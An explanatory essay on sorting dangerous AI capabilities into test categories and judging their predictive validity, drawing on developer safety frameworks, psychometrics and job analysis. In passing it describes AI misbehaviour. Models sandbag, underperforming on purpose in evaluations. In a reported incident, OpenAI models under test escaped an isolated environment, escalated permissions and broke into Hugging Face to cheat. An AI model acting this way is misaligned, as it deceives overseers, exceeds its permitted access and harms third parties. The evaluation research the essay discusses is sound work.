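# Dividing dangerous AI capabilities into categories whose test scores predict real-world risk

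## How dangerous capabilities are tested and what it means for a test to predict

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Companies that build the most capable models, called frontier models, run these evaluations before release, and some governments run their own. They sort the tests into categories, such as biology or cyber attack, and summarize each category with one score or verdict. These results help determine who may use the model and with what safeguards.

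The categories started out as lists of threats. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, is based on an analysis of the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, and its thresholds mark the minimum capability a model needs for each path to work. This is a sensible way to choose which threats to worry about, but it doesn't show that the tests in one category all measure the same thing, or that a model with a higher score is more dangerous in the real world. Psychologists who test people for jobs and schools face the same problem, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from their field, psychometrics.

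### From a test result to a decision

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an association of large AI developers, distinguishes benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled trials. A benchmark is a standardised set of questions or tasks, usually marked automatically. In red-teaming, people act as attackers and try to get harmful help from the model. A controlled trial compares how well one group of people does with the model and another does with only ordinary resources such as web search. The difference is called the uplift.

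Developers mostly want to know the upper limit of a model's ability, so they test the model before adding safeguards and give it tools, extra training and carefully written instructions. The Forum calls this a maximal capability evaluation. Safeguard evaluations come later and measure how much of that ability outsiders can still access.

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold for each Critical Capability Level, the level at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. When a model sets off the alert, staff assess how close it is to the level and plan a response. If it has reached the level, they write a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must agree before any outside release. A model that reaches no level counts as acceptable without these steps, so if the tests miss an ability, little except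 monitoring after release is likely to catch it.

OpenAI faced such a decision in 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, and the company does not deploy a model at High until it judges the safeguards sufficient. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI was unable to rule out Critical cyber capability in a coming model, Astra. OpenAI ran more tests, and on 1 September *Path to Astra* reported that the model can, with the right tools and access, discover unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical threshold, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response.

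OpenAI also got a forecast wrong in the same weeks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one of the company's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

Anthropic relies more on argument. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, and the company cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive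 and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination on it. Since 2024, the company has not named in advance the evaluations that will show whether a model has passed a threshold, arguing that prespecified tests might miss new risks or err on the side of caution. Practice varies among other developers too. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the non-profit evaluator METR, found that eight developers' policies set conditions for halting development and seven address, at least to some extent, how to draw out a model's full ability.

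At all three companies, then, people make the final judgment, weighing the test score along with factors that no test of the model measures, such as whether a rival's model with weaker safeguards already offers the same help.

### The categories in late 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, has four thresholds. OpenAI has three "tracked categories". It announced in August that it was rewriting its framework, but its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, still uses them. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework dates from April. Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm (CBRN), cyber offence, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. One developer's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) uses the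 same four as its primary categories.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds: known weapons and novel ones | Tracked category | Part of CBRN | Part of CBRN |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Under research, not tracked | Part of CBRN | Part of CBRN |
| Cyber attack | No threshold | Tracked category | Own domain | Own category |
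| AI research by AI | Threshold for automated research | Tracked category, "AI self-improvement" | Joint domain with misalignment | Within loss of control |
| Misalignment or loss of control | Threshold for high-stakes settings | Parts of it under research | Joint domain with AI research | Own category |
| Manipulation and persuasion | No threshold | Outside the framework | Own domain, exploratory | Own category |

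The companies differ most on cyber attack. It is the subject of OpenAI's first Critical finding, while Anthropic may well test for cyber skills but sets no threshold for them in its policy. The companies differ similarly on persuasion. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved it to product rules and misuse investigations, while Google DeepMind keeps a level for it and calls the research behind that level nascent. OpenAI also uses a second list of risks, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers those defined by EU and Californian law.

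The same category can also cover different outcomes. Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. Its threshold for novel weapons concerns a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Google DeepMind's level concerns actors with low to medium resources and also covers nuclear and radiological threats. A model could plausibly help the person with basic training a lot and the well-funded team almost not at all, so a "biology score" has no fixed meaning unless the test specifies the person and the task.

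Developers redraw the boundaries between categories fairly often. Google DeepMind's April update merged misalignment and AI research into one domain, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. In 2024, Anthropic downgraded a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own from a threshold to a checkpoint. It had concluded that the ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for the stronger safeguards. Anthropic's stated reasons for such changes concern threats and safeguards, not evidence about which test results correlate.

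### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The misalignment categories differ from the rest because the danger depends on a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A *Safety and Security Framework* from August 2025 defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its list of possible sources includes self-replication, which is an ability, and deception and power-seeking, which are at least partly tendencies.

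Testers can show that a model lacks an ability by pushing it as hard as they can and seeing it fail. Showing that it lacks a tendency requires watching what it does without that pressure, ideally when it has no sign that it is being tested. In Anthropic's policy, an argument for safety has separate parts for assessments showing that a model could not carry out unnoticed sabotage and for evidence that it is not inclined to deceive or sabotage. Google DeepMind similarly allows a model with a worrying level of stealth if the company judges that the model very probably lacks that inclination.

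A model's tendencies can also distort tests of its abilities. A model that refuses a question about pathogens scores the same as a model that does not know the answer. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and its low score then looks like a real lack of ability. Test scores therefore measure capability only if the testers have got the model to try.

### Three types of assessment

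Developers infer risk from capability scores in a few ways. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three types of assessment, each of which relies on a different assumption.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already cleared. For example, the developer can give both models a harmless test such as LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical biology research tasks. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer infers that it poses no greater risk. This method requires few resources, but it works only if models with lower benchmark scores are less dangerous.

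A bottleneck assessment tests one step that experts believe holds attackers back. For example, if they believe that novices fail because they lack laboratory skill, testers can check whether the model enables beginners to carry out a routine, harmless laboratory procedure. If the beginners still fail with its help, this suggests that the obstacle remains, provided the experts picked the right one.

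In a threat simulation assessment, people or models attempt a safe version of a long stretch of the sequence. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, cites a recent case in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three benign organisms in a simulated laboratory and design a two-stage check of the results. In the Forum's more demanding version, novices attempt the steps both with and without the model. Simulation can work even if nobody has guessed the bottleneck, but it has to resemble the real thing and costs far more.

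The Forum suggests using them roughly in that order, moving to a more resource-intensive method when a less intensive one cannot give reassurance. It also asks that assessments be valid, meaning that they measure the capabilities they claim to measure and provide reliable evidence about risk. A test can meet one of these requirements and fail the other.

### The vocabulary of prediction

A test's criterion is the outcome it is meant to predict. For a test of laboratory knowledge, the criterion might be the share of novices who complete a real procedure with the model's help.

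The usual measure of how closely test and criterion move together is the correlation coefficient, *r*. For a set of models with test scores *x* and outcomes *y*, take each model's distance from the average on both. Then

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² · Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²]

The value of *r* lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means there is no straight-line relation. Suppose five models score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a test, and their outcomes on the criterion are 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5. The outcomes follow the order of the scores except for two swapped neighbouring pairs. The numerator is 8 and the denominator is 10, so *r* is 0.8. Its square, 0.64, is the share of the variation in outcomes that a straight line fitted to the scores accounts for.

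Predictive validity is the correlation between test scores and later outcomes. Content validity and construct validity help explain why it is high or low.

Content validity is the degree to which a test covers the work that matters. A multiple-choice test on laboratory methods leaves out handling the equipment, and someone who knows the work can see this gap without any data.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. If a model's score drops when testers reword the questions, the test is partly measuring sensitivity to phrasing. Convergent evidence for construct validity is that scores on different tests of the same ability correlate, for example when models that do well on written troubleshooting also do well at planning experiments. Discriminant evidence is that scores on tests of different abilities correlate less. Convergent evidence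 proves little without discriminant evidence, since scores on two biology tests might correlate only because generally capable models do well on both.

A test with construct validity, meaning that it measures what it claims to measure, may not predict real-world risk. Even a perfect test of laboratory knowledge will predict poorly if people fail because they cannot obtain materials. A test can also predict well while measuring something other than what it claims to measure.

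### Three tests of a category

Whether a category deserves its own score comes down to three questions, all of them answerable with data, at least in principle.

The tasks in a category should rank models in a similar order. If models rank one way on recalling biological facts and another way on planning laboratory work, an average of the two scores describes neither ability. Tasks also need to correlate more strongly with others in their category than with tasks outside it. If biology tasks correlate at 0.9 with one another and at 0.9 with cyber tasks, the scores provide no evidence that the two categories are distinct.

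Does the score track the criterion? This is predictive validity, and it needs outcomes from outside the test. More benchmarks cannot supply it.

A category score adds to a general score only by capturing something predictive that the general score misses. Strong models tend to be strong at many things, so a single dimension, the general factor, may explain much of what a category score appears to predict. Suppose a category score and a general score each correlate at 0.6 with the outcome they are meant to predict. If they correlate at 0.9 with each other, the best weighted combination of the two correlates with the outcome at only about 0.62, which hardly justifies a second test. If they correlate at 0.5 with each other, the combination reaches about 0.69.

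Current practice partly assumes that general ability accounts for most of a model's performance in dangerous fields. For relative assessments, the Frontier Model Forum recommends benchmarks of broad skills such as mathematical reasoning, because these correlate strongly with performance in specialised fields and can spare developers exhaustive tests in the dangerous ones. It adds that a model might improve in one narrow, risky area while its general scores stay the same. If such cases are rare, separate categories add little to a forecast, but if they are common, relative assessments will sometimes clear a model that has become more dangerous in one area.

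Risk ratings alone cannot show whether the categories measure separate capabilities. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both of its GPT-6.2 models Critical for cyber and High for biology and chemistry, while only Astra reached High for self-improvement. This pattern could reflect a distinct self-improvement capability, but one general score with a different cut-off for each category could also produce it, as long as Astra is the stronger model overall.

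A category that fails the third question may still be convenient for deciding when to turn on safeguards. The safeguards against poisoning differ from those against hacking, which is a reason to set separate thresholds, but it doesn't show that the separate scores carry separate information.

### Why the criterion is hard to observe

Answering the second and third questions requires data on outcomes, and there is almost none for the gravest harms. Catastrophes are rare, and nobody can stage one to check a benchmark. If no model in a comparison has contributed to a catastrophe, the outcome is zero for every model, so the denominator of the formula above is also zero and the correlation is undefined.

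Testing also changes the outcomes it is supposed to predict. When a model scores high, its developer adds safeguards or restricts access, and if these work, no harm follows. The most capable models may then look harmless in incident records. Attackers also hide what they do, so even after a real attack, it may be unclear which model helped or whether the attacker would have succeeded without it.

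Researchers therefore use stand-ins, such as novices' success at harmless laboratory work, attacks on simulated networks, records of flaws in real software, and experts' estimates. A test can correlate well with a stand-in and still be a poor predictor of what happens in reality. For example, if a test correlates at 0.8 with success in a simulated attack, and success in the simulation correlates at 0.5 with success in a real one, those two figures alone allow a correlation between the test and real success anywhere from about −0.12 to 0.92.

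AI research is a partial exception, because developers can observe it directly in their own work. Google DeepMind defines its first level for AI research by an outcome rather than an ability. The level is reached when staff have used the model to speed up AI development and progress has risen substantially above historical rates. Anthropic's threshold likewise depends partly on whether the company observes or expects a doubling of the rate of progress, with automation as a plausible cause. Yet Anthropic has found even this threshold hard to define precisely. In July 2026 it decided that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing it by as much, leaving the overall rate flat.

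## Job analysis: finding categories in the work an attack requires

Industrial psychologists often have to choose a test before they have any outcomes to check it against. A company may be hiring for a job that didn't exist last year, or for one that only four people hold, which is too few for a meaningful correlation between test scores and job performance. In such cases psychologists start with job analysis, the systematic study of the tasks, knowledge and abilities that a piece of work requires. Job analysis also offers a way to draw up categories for AI tests without data from actual catastrophes.

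*The analysis of work in the twentieth and twentyfirst centuries* (Sanchez and Levine, 2001) describes two inferences in getting from the work to a test: from the tasks to the human attributes they demand, and from those attributes to a test that measures them. Either inference can be wrong, and employers in the United States sometimes have to defend them in court. Dallas had applicants for its fire service climb a six-foot fence within a set time, and more women than men failed. When a court asked what this had to do with the job, the city produced a job analysis showing that the average local fence was six feet high and that firefighters often had to climb one. A developer who puts a task into a cyber or biology test should be able to give similar evidence that the task is relevant to an attack.

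### Ways to describe a job

The most literal method is the task inventory, a long list of specific tasks. People who hold the job rate each task for how often they do it and how important it is, and sometimes for how difficult it is or how long it takes. The tasks are usually about as specific as "Cleans teeth using a water-pick", an example from *A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability* (Dierdorff and Wilson, 2003).

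Success at a job often depends on a few moments that a list of routine tasks would obscure. *The critical incident technique* (Flanagan, 1954) sets out a method for finding them, which grew out of the US Army Air Forces' wartime programme for selecting aircrew. Witnesses describe particular occasions when someone did the work unusually well or badly, including what led to it and what resulted. The analyst then sorts the accounts into groups, so the categories come from the incidents rather than from a list drawn up beforehand. For cyber attacks, the nearest equivalent would be a collection of detailed breach reports, but it would over-represent successful attacks, since those that fail early probably never get reported.

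Neither method makes it easy to compare one job with another. To solve this, the psychologist Ernest McCormick described what workers do in general terms, such as taking in information or dealing with other people, and left out the technology. *The Development and Background of the Position Analysis Questionnaire* (McCormick, Jeanneret and Mecham, 1969) presents a form with 194 such elements in six divisions, which analysts can use for a clerk as well as a machinist. McCormick and his colleagues had already assembled data on 882 jobs.

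O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database, describes about 1,000 occupations at several levels. It lists broad work activities that apply across the economy and some tasks specific to each occupation, and it separately rates the knowledge, skills and abilities that workers need. The broad descriptions allow comparison but leave out detail, and anyone designing categories for AI tests faces the same tradeoff. A model's result on a task built around one software flaw is weak evidence of how it would handle other flaws, but a score for "reasoning" is too general to predict much about any particular attack.

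### Inferring validity from the parts of a job

Once analysts have split many jobs into shared elements, they can use synthetic validity to estimate how well a test would work for a job on which nobody has tried it. *Synthetic validity* (Phillips, 2005) describes the basic tool as a matrix with job elements on one side and tests on the other. Each cell holds the evidence on whether that test predicts performance on that element. For a new job, the analyst looks up its elements and combines the test's validities for them.

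A simple version of the arithmetic treats performance on the whole job as a weighted sum of performance on its components. Let *rᵢ* be the test's correlation with component *i*, *wᵢ* the weight of that component, and *rᵢⱼ* the correlation between components *i* and *j*. If all the components are on the same standardised scale, the test's correlation with the whole job is

*r* = Σ *wᵢrᵢ* / √(Σᵢ Σⱼ *wᵢwⱼrᵢⱼ*)

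Suppose a job has three equally weighted components that correlate with one another at 0.5. If a test correlates at 0.6 with the first component and at 0.3 with each of the other two, its estimated validity is 1.2 divided by the square root of 6, or 0.49.

This is attractive for dangerous capabilities because testers can observe whether models succeed at harmless versions of the separate steps and check benchmark scores against those results. The formula above uses a sum, which is reasonable for most jobs because strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. But an intruder who never gets into the network gains nothing from being good at copying files out of it. When every step is necessary, the chances of success at each step have to be multiplied together, so the sum will overrate a model that is very weak at one of them.

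The matrix also needs filling in. In *Validation Is Like Motor Oil*, Johnson, Steel and colleagues (2010) argue that synthetic validation is the best approach in many situations, but acknowledge that practitioners seldom use it. They propose a database covering jobs across the US economy to supply the prediction equations. For AI, someone would have to build the equivalent from simulations and incident records.

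### A job analysis of cyber attack

Google DeepMind staff have done something close to a job analysis of hacking. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) starts from more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyber attacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group across more than 20 countries. Many were mundane, such as looking up published software flaws, making fraudulent business emails more persuasive, or having a model add encryption to malicious code the attackers already had.

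From these records and collections of past incidents, the team chose seven typical attack sequences, favouring those that are common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. They are:

- phishing
- malware, such as ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a site with traffic
- "man-in-the-middle" attacks, which intercept messages between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields
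- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages
- zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

The team divided each sequence into seven phases, following a standard model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. To find which phases cost the most, they asked ten offensive-security experts from Google to assess thirteen damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet and WannaCry. For each phase, an expert estimated the working days and direct expenses that a Google security specialist of median skill would need to repeat it without AI. The team converted days into dollars using a salary of $500,000, and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

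| Phase | What the attacker does | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 19.2% | 7 |
| Weaponization | Builds the malicious tool | 35.9% | 9 |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 8.3% | 4 |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to make it run | 9.8% | 4 |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 3.2% | 2 |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines from outside | 6.4% | 3 |
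| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 17.6% | 5 |

The 12,000 records correspond to the frequency ratings in a task inventory, and the cost estimates correspond to the importance ratings. Thirteen attacks is a small sample, and the last row shows how much one attack can affect the results. Without SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign, the share for actions on objectives drops to 11.0%, and the average cost of that phase drops from $525,000 to $16,500.

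To test models on the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues then used 50 tasks from the library of Pattern Labs, a company that builds cyber evaluations. The library is unpublished, so the tasks were unlikely to be in a model's training data. Each was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. An experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash could run 30 commands per challenge and solved 11 of the 50: both trivial tasks, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It often got command syntax wrong or kept trying small variations of an approach that had already failed.

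The success rates were 40% for operational security (avoiding detection and identification), 30% for malware development, 11% for gathering information and 6% for exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 22% overall. The team considered operational security relevant mainly to installation and to command and control, which together accounted for less than 10% of the cost of the historical attacks. A model that improved only at operational security would therefore make attacks harder to spot without making them much cheaper.

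These rates are fragile because they rest on few tasks. If each task belongs to one skill group, the percentages and the total fit only groups of 15, 10, 9 and 16 tasks, and the two lowest rates each come from a single solved task. Results from one model also cannot show whether the groups are separate capabilities. The scores are long out of date as a guide to what AI can do. About a year and a half later, OpenAI judged its Astra model capable of attacking many well-protected systems unaided. The method is still useful because it gives each task a documented reason for being in the test. This gives the test content validity, but its predictive validity still has to be shown.

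The bottlenecks will also move. If AI cut the cost of weaponization by 90% and changed nothing else, the average shares imply that the whole attack would cost about a third less. Exploitation would rise from 10% of the cost to 14%, and delivery from 8% to 12%. Both would then pass the 10% mark, though neither would be any harder than before. The analysis therefore needs redoing as models improve, and Rodriguez and colleagues intend to keep updating theirs. Cost is also an imperfect guide to where attackers fail, since a cheap step can go wrong often.

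### A task list for AI research

AI research is easier to analyse than crime because analysts can interview and observe the people who do it. But O\*NET is little help. Its closest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task listed there is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything an AI engineer does. If a model's benchmark scores rise, the entry is too broad to show which part of the work has become easier to automate.

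In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists more than 60 tasks at leading AI companies, in six categories that follow the research cycle. It compiled the list from a literature review and brainstorming. One category, "Run", covers monitoring training runs, keeping large clusters of hardware working, and keeping models available to the public. The group considered organising the list by stage of model development, but tasks such as writing code for experiments would then have appeared several times.

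Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A rating of 2 means that AI speeds up parts of the task while a person directs the work and reviews everything. A rating of 4 means that AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective and suggests that researchers could improve on them with surveys, company benchmarks, and logs of what staff use AI for.

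The most useful part of the proposal may be its rule for drawing boundaries between tasks. Epoch AI split a task in two whenever it thought AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times. Each boundary is therefore a prediction that later ratings can prove wrong. If AI always automates two tasks together, they can be merged. The threat lists in company frameworks have no comparable rule.

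A count of automated tasks would still be a poor measure of progress on its own. AI could take over 55 of 60 tasks and barely speed up research if the other five limit its pace. Epoch AI notes that a forecast would have to identify which tasks need automating before progress accelerates sharply.

### Domain, step or ability

These examples divide the work into steps. Company frameworks mostly divide it by threat domain, such as biology or cyber, and psychologists might prefer to divide it by underlying ability.

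The case for dividing capabilities by domain is that attacks in different domains require different resources besides a model. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno compares an attacker's resources to a ladder. A novice, a laboratory and a state start with different rungs in place, and AI adds some of the missing ones. In a cyberattack, AI can add nearly all of them because the whole operation happens on computers. A biological attack also requires materials and laboratory work, and a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium and specialised plants. A model with the same general level of skill across domains could therefore pose a serious risk in one and a slight risk in another, and safeguards also differ by domain.

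The steps of an attack are concrete enough to test, and defenders can act on the results. Steps also recur across attacks. For example, reconnaissance is part of both phishing and zero-day attacks, so evidence about it is relevant to both, which is the idea behind synthetic validity. A score for a whole domain combines steps at which AI may improve at very different rates.

The argument for using abilities as categories is that results on particular tasks generalise badly. The OECD's *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* points out that computers beat the best humans at chess in the late 1990s but needed about 20 more years to do so at Go, using completely different methods. It recommends a list of 14 abilities, including planning, communication, quantitative reasoning and understanding other minds. José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold compiled the list from research on humans,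 animals and AI, listing two abilities separately if a system could conceivably master one and fail at the other. A short list like this could cover threats nobody has thought of yet and give a warning before a model can complete any dangerous task.

But chess and Go both seem to require planning, so someone who saw a chess computer's high "planning" score might well have wrongly expected it to play Go. The OECD chapter warns that categories built for people can mislead when applied to AI, because some abilities occur together in humans only by accident of biology. Without data on AI systems, a list of abilities is a set of guesses about which task scores will be correlated.

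Linking abilities to threats is also a large job. *A Systematic Approach to AI Risk Analysis Through Cognitive Capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong that its author says took 30 to 60 minutes, suggests working out which risks each combination of cognitive abilities would enable. The 14 abilities alone have 16,383 combinations. Fifty abilities, the top of the post's range, have about a quadrillion. The post suggests using AI or a crowd of volunteers for the analysis, but someone would still have to check the answers.

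Steps seem to be the best unit for writing tests. Test writers still need the domain to specify who the attacker is and what they already have. Abilities may explain why scores on different steps rise together, but prediction tests are needed to find out whether ability scores improve forecasts.

Breaking the work into finer steps helps only if it changes the test. Sanchez and Levine describe a 1980 experiment in which personnel specialists received job descriptions produced by different methods of analysis and then designed very similar exams. Similarly, splitting reconnaissance into 30 sub-steps is wasted effort if testers then choose the same five tasks they would have chosen anyway.

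### How far expert raters agree

All of these methods depend on people's judgments about work. Dierdorff and Wilson combined 299 estimates of reliability from 46 studies, on a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent. Reliability between different raters of the same job averaged 0.77 for specific tasks and 0.61 for general activities. In *Effects of descriptor specificity and observability on incumbent work analysis ratings*, Dierdorff and Morgeson (2009) found the same tendency among 47,137 workers in more than 300 occupations. Workers' ratings of vague things that nobody can see, such as personality traits, were less reliable and depended more on the individual rater. These results favour basing categories on the steps in an attack rather than on the abilities it requires.

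However, the averages overstate the reliability of small panels. Dierdorff and Wilson also adjusted the figures to a standard number of raters and items. With 25 raters and 100 items, reliability was slightly higher for specific tasks (0.57) than for general activities (0.52). With five raters, it was lower for specific tasks (0.31 against 0.38). Reliability also depended on the type of question. With five raters, it was 0.43 for ratings of a task's importance and 0.23 for ratings of the time spent on it.

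Rodriguez and colleagues asked for something close to the second of these, working days, and used even fewer raters. For seven of the attacks, two experts made independent assessments and then compared their reasoning. For the other six, one expert made an assessment and a colleague commented on it. The experts gave ranges instead of single numbers and had detailed descriptions of what the attackers did, which should have helped. But all ten came from one company, so they may share blind spots that agreement among them wouldn't reveal.

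Judging AI is even harder. In 2022 the OECD asked 12 computer scientists how confident they were that AI could carry out 13 tasks from vocational exams. Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* reports that at least seven of the 12 gave the same answer on nine tasks, which counted as agreement, and that they split on the other four. One expert's average confidence across the tasks was 30% and another's was 73%. The organisers then asked the experts to rate AI on the capabilities behind each task, using 18 categories borrowed from the consultancy McKinsey, but the experts found the categories unclear and the scales confusing.

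Disagreement can still be informative. *Interrater Agreement of Incumbent Job Specification Importance Ratings* attributes much of the disagreement among workers with the same job title to titles that cover different kinds of work. Experts who argue about whether a model is dangerous "in biology" may likewise have different attackers in mind. Specifying the attacker might settle part of the argument, so it is worth trying before averaging their answers.

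### Obstacles that are not skills

A model's test scores predict little about real-world risk when attackers lack something that no model can supply, such as enriched uranium. Musheno similarly argues that AI can produce any amount of propaganda without supplying an audience that trusts the source.

Job analysts partly address this problem by recording the setting and equipment of a job as well as the worker's activities. A list of attack steps could similarly mark each obstacle as knowledge, practical skill, material, money or access, so that testers could concentrate on the obstacles a model might remove. The dollar figures of Rodriguez and colleagues combine direct expenses with the cost of labour, so the published shares don't show how much of a phase is work that a model could take over.

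The line between skill and resources can also shift. Musheno cites research suggesting that AI could help with procurement as well as design in a state that already has a civilian nuclear industry. Money is also a weaker barrier when most of it goes to wages, as it did in many of the historical cyber attacks. Anyone who lists money as an obstacle should therefore check what it would be spent on.

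### Routes that no human would take

Job analysis describes how people do the work, and a model may do it differently. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise results, which AI systems may not need to do if they can share findings in other ways. It adds that future systems could make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, in which case its task list would not cover what they were doing.

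The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 followed an unexpected route. According to Musheno's account, OpenAI's models were taking a cyber test in an isolated environment. They used a previously unknown flaw to get out, gained wider permissions, moved from system to system and broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. A list of the skills needed to solve the set problems would not have included any of this. Most of the steps were familiar, though. Exploiting a flaw and spreading through a network both fit the phases in the table above, so the list of steps was more accurate than the assumption about what the target would be.

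As a precaution, testers can define each step by its result, such as gaining control of a machine, and let the model choose the method. They can then read the record of what it did and add any new methods to the list. Psychologists do something similar for jobs that are about to change. They ask experts to rate the work as it is now and as they expect it to be, or to imagine a specific scenario, such as air traffic controllers moving from the tower to screens in a dark room. Sanchez and Levine caution that such ratings are forecasts, which analysts should check against how the job turns out.

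## Personnel selection: how well work samples predict job performance

Job analysis lists the tasks and abilities a job involves, but it doesn't show whether a test built from that list will predict job performance. Employers can find out by comparing the test scores of the people they hire with how well those people later do the job. Psychologists have made such comparisons since the first decade of the twentieth century. Their results are relevant to AI developers, who also have to choose between testing a general ability and testing a realistic piece of the work.

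### Signs and samples

In 1968 the psychologists Wernimont and Campbell distinguished signs from samples. A sign is a test of a general trait, such as intelligence, that an employer uses to predict how someone will behave at work. A sample is some of the behaviour itself. An employer hiring a mechanic could get a sign from a reasoning test, or a sample by having the applicant repair a gearbox. *Work Samples as Measures of Performance* (Smith, 1991) recounts their view that psychologists relied too heavily on signs. They advised employers to look for examples of the required behaviour in an applicant's past work and, if there were none, to set up a simulation. A work sample is a standardised test in which the applicant does a realistic piece of the job.

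A test that resembles the job should predict performance better for several reasons. The employer has less to infer, since someone who repairs a gearbox in the test can probably repair one at work. The job may also require combining abilities, which separate tests of each ability would miss. A realistic task also shows working habits that a written test does not. Smith also mentions less favorable explanations, that work samples may simply pick out people with experience and that applicants may try harder at a test that looks like the job.

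Work samples have predicted job performance in some studies but not in others. In 1972 Campion had maintenance mechanics at a food-processing company install pulleys, repair a gearbox and align a motor. Their scores correlated with all three of their supervisors' ratings, while none of the written tests he gave them had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings. A year earlier, Inskeep had tried three tasks for sewing-machine operators that were almost identical to parts of their job, but the scores did not predict what the operators earned at piece rates. The correlations were −0.02, −0.06 and −0.08. Inskeep offered no explanation, but Smith suspects that earnings were a poor measure of performance.

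### Why the figure for work samples fell

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) was for years the standard reference on hiring tests. It summarised 19 selection methods using meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Work samples had the highest validity, at 0.54. Tests of general mental ability, or intelligence, and structured interviews both had a validity of 0.51. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers by a fixed scheme. Tests of job knowledge had a validity of 0.48.

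The evidence behind the 0.54 was weak. Schmidt and Hunter took it from a 1984 analysis. *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth, Bobko and McFarland, 2005) reports that this analysis left no record of its studies. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) traces the figure to a 1974 narrative review, in which Roth and colleagues found several faults. The review counted some written tests of job knowledge as work samples. Some of its studies included only the best and worst thirds of the people tested, which inflates the correlation. In others, the people who judged job performance already knew the work-sample scores or had given the test themselves. Roth and colleagues pooled six results with this last fault and got an average correlation of 0.69.

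They then collected 54 studies without these faults. The average correlation was 0.26, or 0.33 after correcting for errors in measuring job performance. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the performance measure's reliability, meaning its consistency. If two supervisors' ratings of the same workers correlate at 0.60, the corrected figure is 0.26 / √0.60, or 0.34. Roth and colleagues used reliabilities of 0.60 for ratings and 0.80 for objective measures such as output, so their result is slightly lower.

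Sackett and colleagues adopted the 0.33 figure unchanged. The drop from the old figure to this one came from better data. It is unrelated to the dispute described below, because neither figure includes a correction for range restriction.

| Selection method | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | Validity that about nine settings in ten should exceed (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
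| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
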